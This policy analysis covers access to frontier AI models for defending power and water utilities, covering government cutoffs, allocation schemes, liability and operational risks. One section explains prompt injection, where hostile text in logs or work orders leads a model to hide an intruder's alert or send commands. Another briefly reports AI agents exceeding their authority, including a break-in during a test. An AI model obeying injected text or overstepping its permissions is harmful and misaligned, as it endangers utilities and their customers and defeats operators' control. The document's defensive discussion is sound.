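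The first step is the weakest. The paper concedes that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and that a poor country would almost certainly get more protection from fixing those than from training a model. A critic could add that June was a single case and that most foreign users regained access within three weeks. One reply is that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. Satellite navigation is a partial precedent. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo. This shows that allies will spend billions to avoid depending on Washington, but it doesn't show that Washington is likely to cut them off.

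Foreign governments also have some control over open-weight models. China could stop its companies from publishing future models, and in July there were reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese ones. Nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a country has already downloaded, but the country still needs the hardware to run it. The developer of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, recommends at least 64 AI chips.

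Many countries never had early access because Project Glasswing included none of their organisations. Their operators could benefit only through suppliers in the programme.

### A European grid operator

To see how much this dependence matters, suppose a European grid operator pays an American company for a hosted frontier model. The model checks the operator's firewall rules once a month. Every day, it also sorts 2,000 security alerts and passes about 20 to staff.

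If the US government cuts off foreign users again, as it did in June, the power stays on because the relays and controllers run without the model. The firewall check can wait 19 days, which is how long it took from the first letter to Fable's return abroad. The alerts are more urgent, because about 38,000 would arrive in that time and staff who normally read 20 a day could not read them all. The operator probably couldn't claim compensation, because few contracts covered a withdrawal required by law.

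A second American supplier would solve only part of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each supplier has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, and that there is a separate 5 percent chance that Washington cuts off foreign users of all American models. An operator with one supplier would then have a 9.8 percent chance of losing the service that year. Adding a second would lower it to 5.2 percent, nearly all of it from the risk of a government cutoff. The second supplier would help more in a repeat of June 2026, when the department's letter went to only one company.

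The operator can deal with most of the remaining risk by keeping an open-weight model on hardware in Europe, perhaps shared with neighbouring operators. Sorting alerts doesn't take a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends storing the parameters locally, securing enough hardware to run them, and regularly practising the switch to the local model. The operator would still lose the frontier model's help in finding new flaws, but its equipment makers do most of that work. But a European manufacturer could lose its model on the same day, and can't replace it as easily. The paper's case for access guarantees is therefore stronger for makers of grid equipment than for the operators that use it.

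### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defenders can lose access too, for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

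The instruction covered every federal agency, including CISA, which had no part in the argument about weapons. Less than six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the government had told its own defenders to avoid the company, one of the most useful suppliers they could have had.

Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California suspended the president's instruction, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate Pentagon designation while it considered the case. The appeals court did not decide whether the designation was lawful. Anthropic has since resumed working with other parts of the government. It is one of the six companies in the White House accord, and it reviews applications for its most restricted tier of access together with the government, but neither arrangement settles the dispute with the Pentagon.

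Like the grid operator, an agency can protect itself from such disputes by using more than one supplier. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs American national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems. Small utilities have less choice because they usually get whatever model their security vendor uses.

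### Four ways to assign the authority

Governments could let AI companies decide who gets access, require licences, create a public body that allocates access, or agree on rules with other countries. The ratings below are judgements, partly based on how companies and governments have behaved in 2026.

| Arrangement | Speed | Accountability | Fairness | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion | Days to weeks | Low, with no outside appeal | Favours large organisations | High, since the company has a commercial interest |
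| Government licensing | Fast to block, slower to approve | Good if the rules are public | Equal rules, but a heavier burden on small developers | High if large developers help write the rules |
| Public allocation | Slow to set up, then perhaps weeks | Good, if applicants can appeal | Can put urgent public need first | Moderate, from industries that lobby for priority |
| International arrangement | Years | Weak, because governments negotiate in private | Best for countries without frontier developers | High, because the producing countries have most power |

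When a company decides who gets access, it can act quickly and adapt to each new model, but its decisions depend on what it happens to notice. Anthropic, for example, at first left out the makers of industrial controllers. A public regulator could have made the same mistake, but the manufacturers would have had a way to complain.

Licensing would make companies answerable to an outside authority, but the events of 2026 show that government control is not automatically accountable. The Commerce Department acted on unpublished criteria in June, and the White House let large developers read its review framework but kept it secret from the public. A licensing law would need to require the government to publish its rules and its reasons for each refusal, withholding only details that would help an attacker.

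A public body that allocates access could rank applicants by how soon people would be hurt if a service failed. A supplier to 500 small waterworks would then rank higher than its revenue suggests. Organ transplant systems work somewhat like this, ranking patients under published rules rather than by their hospital's connections. The comparison is imperfect because many defenders can use the same model, unlike a kidney. The body would mostly be deciding how much risk to accept, so it would need people who could judge an applicant's security. CISA would struggle to take this on after its staff cuts.

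International rules would help the grid operator most, but they are the hardest to agree on. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main existing system for controlling exports with both civilian and military uses, works by consensus, and each member applies the rules through its own law. A few allies could agree sooner on something narrower, such as advance consultation and exemptions for hospitals, power grids and emergency responders.

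These arrangements can be combined. Companies could keep choosing users under published criteria, with a public body to hear appeals from essential services. The government could have the power to block general release, with a time limit on its reviews. It would help to decide on exemptions from withdrawals beforehand, because a government that has just discovered a dangerous flaw in a model's safeguards can't be expected to give a month's notice. The Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners in June, but only two weeks after its first letter. A list of vetted hospitals, grid operators and equipment makers, agreed in advance, could have let them keep access without interruption.

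## Risks of relying on frontier models inside essential services

A utility with reliable access to a frontier model still has to decide what to let the model do, because a mistake that wastes an engineer's morning in one task could stop a pump in another.

Three uses of a frontier model differ most in risk. The model can read code, settings or old logs away from the plant. It can advise operators by following live data and recommending what they should do. It can also control equipment by changing settings itself, for instance by closing a connection or moving a set point.

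| Use | Typical job | What an error can do | What can stop the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Finding flaws in a gateway's code | Waste time or produce a bad patch | Review and testing before installation |
| Advising | Sorting alerts, predicting a pump failure | Lead an operator to do the wrong thing, or nothing | The operator's judgement and other instruments |
| Controlling | Cutting a connection, changing a set point | Stop or damage equipment directly | Fixed rules and physical limits |

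Most current defensive programmes use AI models for reading. Project Glasswing, OSS Scanner and Claude Security all search code. According to SecurityWeek, a person has to approve Claude Security's fixes before deployment. Security products that use Claude to sort alerts use it for advice. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program could include both, depending on how each partner deploys the models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a defensive programme in which a frontier model runs a plant's equipment.

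Simpler AI already runs closer to the machinery than language models do. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries wrote together, notes that some modern PLCs run small predictive models that detect anomalies or balance loads. Language models mostly run on office networks and work on data exported from the plant. This division is sensible because a small model with a few possible outputs is much easier to test than one that can write any command.

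### Bad fixes and hostile text

A fix can pass all its author's tests and still fail on customers' machines. The best-known example, which did not involve AI, is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The company would probably have caught the fault if it had first tried the update on a few hundred customers' machines.

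CrowdStrike is a founding partner in Anthropic's infrastructure programme. Frontier models will give companies like it many more fixes to release, so trying each one on a small group first will matter more.

An attacker can also make a model go wrong. Language models receive both instructions and data as text, so a model may follow an instruction contained in material it was only supposed to analyse. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. An intruder who can add text to a log, a work order or a manual can try to instruct any model that reads it. A model that sorts alerts might then dismiss the one about the intruder, and a model that controls equipment might send a command on the intruder's behalf.

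CISA and its partners recommend that the plant send data out to the model without giving the model a standing connection back in. An attacker who tricks the model then can't use it to send a command. The model could still fail to report a real attack, so the plant should keep some alerts that don't pass through it, such as the message the small town's operator gets whenever anyone changes the PLC's program.

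Models have also exceeded their authority without an attacker's help. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

Neither incident involved a plant, but both are reasons for caution about giving a model privileges in a control system. Denying a model's account permission to change alarm limits is safer than telling the model not to change them, because the restriction works even if the model ignores instructions. Owners should assume that a model may eventually misuse any privilege it has, and grant only those whose worst misuse the plant could survive. A float switch that cuts the pump's power also helps, because it works whether a bad command comes from an intruder or a model. CISA also advises logging a model's actions under a separate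 identity so that investigators can distinguish them from staff actions.

### A list of every weakness

A model that looks for weak points in a utility's network needs the network diagrams, equipment lists and firewall rules, and its output is a list of ways to break in. CISA warns that such engineering documents are highly valuable to attackers and stay useful for years. Volt Typhoon has already stolen such files from utilities.

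An AI company that serves 500 utilities could end up holding 500 of these lists. The records that Anthropic keeps to catch misuse would also help an attacker who stole them. The chat group that used Mythos Preview with help from a contractor's employee got access only to the model, but a thief could try a similar route to customers' files.

Live readings, such as voltages and pressures, usually lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them for much longer. CISA therefore tells owners to specify in their contracts where a vendor stores their data and whether the vendor may train on it.

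Owners can also send less data to outside providers. A model can check whether a firewall rule is dangerous without the town's name, so the town can replace names and addresses with codes. A larger utility could process its most sensitive files in house with an open-weight model.

### When many operators use one model

Suppose 200 utilities use 200 unrelated tools to detect intruders, and each tool has a 5 percent chance of missing a new kind of attack. About ten utilities will miss it. If all 200 use the same model, there might be a 95 percent chance that they all catch the attack and a 5 percent chance that they all miss it. The average number of failures is still ten, but 200 simultaneous failures would do far more harm than ten, because the victims would need the same repair crews and spare parts.

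A shared model also has advantages. Its developer can correct a blind spot for every customer at once, and one very good model may miss less than a mix of mediocre tools. But a utility is better protected if fixed alarm rules can also catch an intruder than if it relies on the model alone.

A hosted model can also stop working. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, to treat AI companies, data centres and AI hardware as critical infrastructure. The group argues that one attack on the systems behind AI could affect many industries. ARI (2026) also wants more information sharing and security research, and would put CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity. The case for protecting these companies is good, but CISA is already short of staff and would have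 another sector to look after. Even with safer data centres, utilities would still need a plan for when the model is unavailable.

American policy encourages this dependence. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed infrastructure providers to integrate AI into their daily operations, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

### Losing the old way of working

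CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss a danger that the AI has missed. They give no measurements of either effect.

Medicine offers some evidence that relying on AI can erode people's skills. After doctors at four Polish centres began using AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies, the share of examinations without AI in which they found such a growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in patients. A plant operator's work is different, but an operator who hasn't run a pump by hand for five years will probably be slower at it.

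The agencies suggest teaching staff to check a model's output against something independent, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of the machine. A utility could also switch the model off for one shift a month.

A utility that has lost those skills is vulnerable if its supplier withdraws the model, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026, or raises the price. If a large utility's model read 5,000 tokens for each of 2,000 alerts a day and wrote 500 tokens about each, it would cost $375 a day, or about $137,000 a year, at the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview. Cheaper models could do much of this work, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling fast, so a utility is more likely to face a sudden cost increase from the end of a subsidy than from a rise in list prices.

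AI companies often retire a model after a few years, so a utility that builds a hosted model into its control room may have to replace it several times during the life of a single pump. Each new model may be better on average but worse at handling some local case, so the utility would have to repeat its tests each time.

### How to keep a way back

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, finds that American infrastructure is coming to depend on AI for core functions, such as managing the power grid, faster than anyone is making that dependence safe. A few private companies receive most of the investment, and few safeguards exist. As AI replaces workers, people will have fewer chances to step in or to reverse a decision.

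AI in turn depends on essential services, including electricity, telecoms and water for its data centres. A blackout could therefore cut a utility off from a hosted model that it needs to recover from the blackout.

The paper argues largely from precedent. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting attacks since. In 2024 the authors warned about society's reliance on a handful of cloud companies, and several large outages followed. They expect AI to cause similar problems with more serious consequences, because a faulty model at a bank may cause an unnecessary fraud alert, while a faulty control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

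Pendleton and colleagues recommend that governments and companies follow established practices for adopting risky technology when they use AI in infrastructure, and that they do so now, before changing course becomes too difficult or expensive. They think the current wave of investment can cover the cost.

The internet precedent is persuasive, since many attackers still get in through the remote connections that utilities set up to save engineers a drive. But the urgency depends on how the model is used. A model that reads code is easy to drop, and according to Pogorelec, projects enrolled in OSS Scanner can pause the reports or leave whenever they like. If a model has replaced the night shift, the utility has to hire and train a new shift before it can drop the model. The paper's warning therefore applies most to models used for control, and to those used for advice where the utility has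 cut staff.

Lee (2026) also argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring their plants. Lee sells such monitoring, but the agencies give similar advice and have no commercial interest in it.

CISA and its partners organise their advice around four principles. Owners should understand the risks of AI, check whether they need it in the plant at all, decide who is responsible for it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. Several of the details bear on frontier models:

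- Owners should first ask whether an established, simpler technology would do the job.
- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant, partly because they can invent plausible but false information.
- AI should have little active control without a person involved, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it.
- The plant should revert to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI's performance falls below a set threshold.
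- Owners should be able to switch off AI features that vendors build into equipment, and should ask whether the equipment works without a constant internet connection.

This advice is good but voluntary. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) pointed out that hospitals could apply it to their energy, ventilation and life-safety systems, where a wrong setting could quickly harm patients. The agencies also concede that current technical standards for AI are mostly written for office IT, so hospitals have no ready-made test that a vendor's product must pass.

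### A substation with seconds to decide

Keeping a person involved takes time that defenders may not have during an attack. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that attackers are using AI to target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, and its 18 recommendations include enabling AI-based defence in OT. The group's members include companies that sell OT security, so they have a commercial interest in that recommendation. Even so, Booz Allen's agents took just over 16 minutes to reach an industrial control network in the laboratory, and an operator on a night shift might not have read the first alert by then.

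Suppose a model monitors a substation that supplies 20,000 customers. It detects commands that appear to come from an intruder preparing to open the circuit breakers, and within seconds it proposes isolating the substation.

"Isolate" could mean cutting the substation's data links or disconnecting it from the grid. If the model cut the data links, electricity would keep flowing and the relays that protect the equipment would keep working, but the control room could not see or operate the substation until a crew arrived. If the model disconnected the substation from the grid, customers would lose power, which would cause much of the harm the attacker intended.

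The following numbers are invented. A successful attack costs $2 million. Cutting the data links costs $20,000 each time, mostly for the crew and the risk of a fault while nobody can operate the substation remotely. Cutting the power costs $400,000. The model catches 95 percent of attacks and raises one false alarm a year. An operator who checks each alarm first takes ten minutes and rejects nine out of ten false alarms, but by then half of the attacks the model caught have succeeded.

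| Response | Average yearly cost, one attack in 100 years | Average yearly cost, one attack in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never isolate | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Cut data links after an operator checks | $13,000 | $55,000 |
| Cut data links automatically | $21,000 | $26,000 |
| Cut power after an operator checks | $52,000 | $102,000 |
| Cut power automatically | $405,000 | $424,000 |

When attacks are rare, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real and automatic isolation costs slightly more than doing nothing, so the operator's check is worth the delay. When attacks are more common, cutting the data links automatically costs less than half as much as waiting for the operator. With these numbers, automation is the better choice if the utility expects an attack more than about once every 52 years. Cutting the power is always a bad response because false alarms cost too much.

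The grid operator might therefore leave automatic isolation off and turn it on only when the government warns of an imminent attack. Automation is easier to justify for actions that cause little disruption and are easy to undo than for those that black out customers.

The calculation covers only one substation. If the operator installs the same model at 500, a faulty update could cut them all off from the control room on the same day, and crews could not reach them all quickly. An attacker might also fake an attack to trigger the isolation. Both problems would be contained by separate software that enforces a fixed limit on how many substations the model can isolate at once.

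A simpler protection may work nearly as well. The utility could program a gateway to block any command that would open more than two breakers within a minute, unless a second person confirms it. The gateway would apply this rule within a fraction of a second, and hostile text couldn't override it. The rule would sometimes delay a legitimate emergency command, so engineers would have to choose the limit carefully.

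### Who pays for a mistake

If a model causes a blackout, customers will probably blame the utility. The utility can try to recover its losses from the company that installed the system, which can try to recover them from the AI developer. Each contract is likely to limit how much can be recovered.

The terms of OSS Scanner are an extreme case, capping Anthropic's liability at $1,000 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic signs CrowdStrike, Hitachi and 9 more to defend power and water*). That is 0.05 percent of the $2 million blackout in the example. There is a case for such a low cap, because the service is free, maintainers choose to join it, and they know that nobody has reviewed the findings. Anthropic might not offer the service if one bad suggestion could cost it millions.

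A contract normally binds only those who agree to it, so the cap may not stop a hospital that never signed the contract from suing. The hospital would still have to show that Anthropic was at fault, and Anthropic could point to the maintainer who accepted the patch and the manufacturer that shipped it.

According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability and Disclaimer of Warranties*, Anthropic's general terms for Claude.ai also make users alone responsible for verifying Claude's answers and do not guarantee that those answers are accurate. That is reasonable when the model is used for reading, since an engineer has time to test a patch. It is harder to accept when the model advises an operator, who may have ten minutes and no second opinion. It makes little sense when the model is in control, because nobody can verify an action that it takes within seconds.

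Liability should shift towards the supplier as the model acts more independently. The developer may know nothing about the plant, and the utility may have granted the model too many privileges. The company that connects the model to the equipment knows something about both, so it is often the best one to hold responsible, provided it has insurance or enough money to pay.

CISA and its partners hold that people remain responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. They advise owners to agree on each party's responsibilities before an incident, and to require vendors to notify them if the vendors discover that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

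Europe's revised product liability directive protects injured people, so a utility can't use it to recover its own losses. A large grid operator can negotiate for better contract terms, but a small town will probably have to accept the standard ones. The town should therefore use a model only for work that someone has the time and skill to check.
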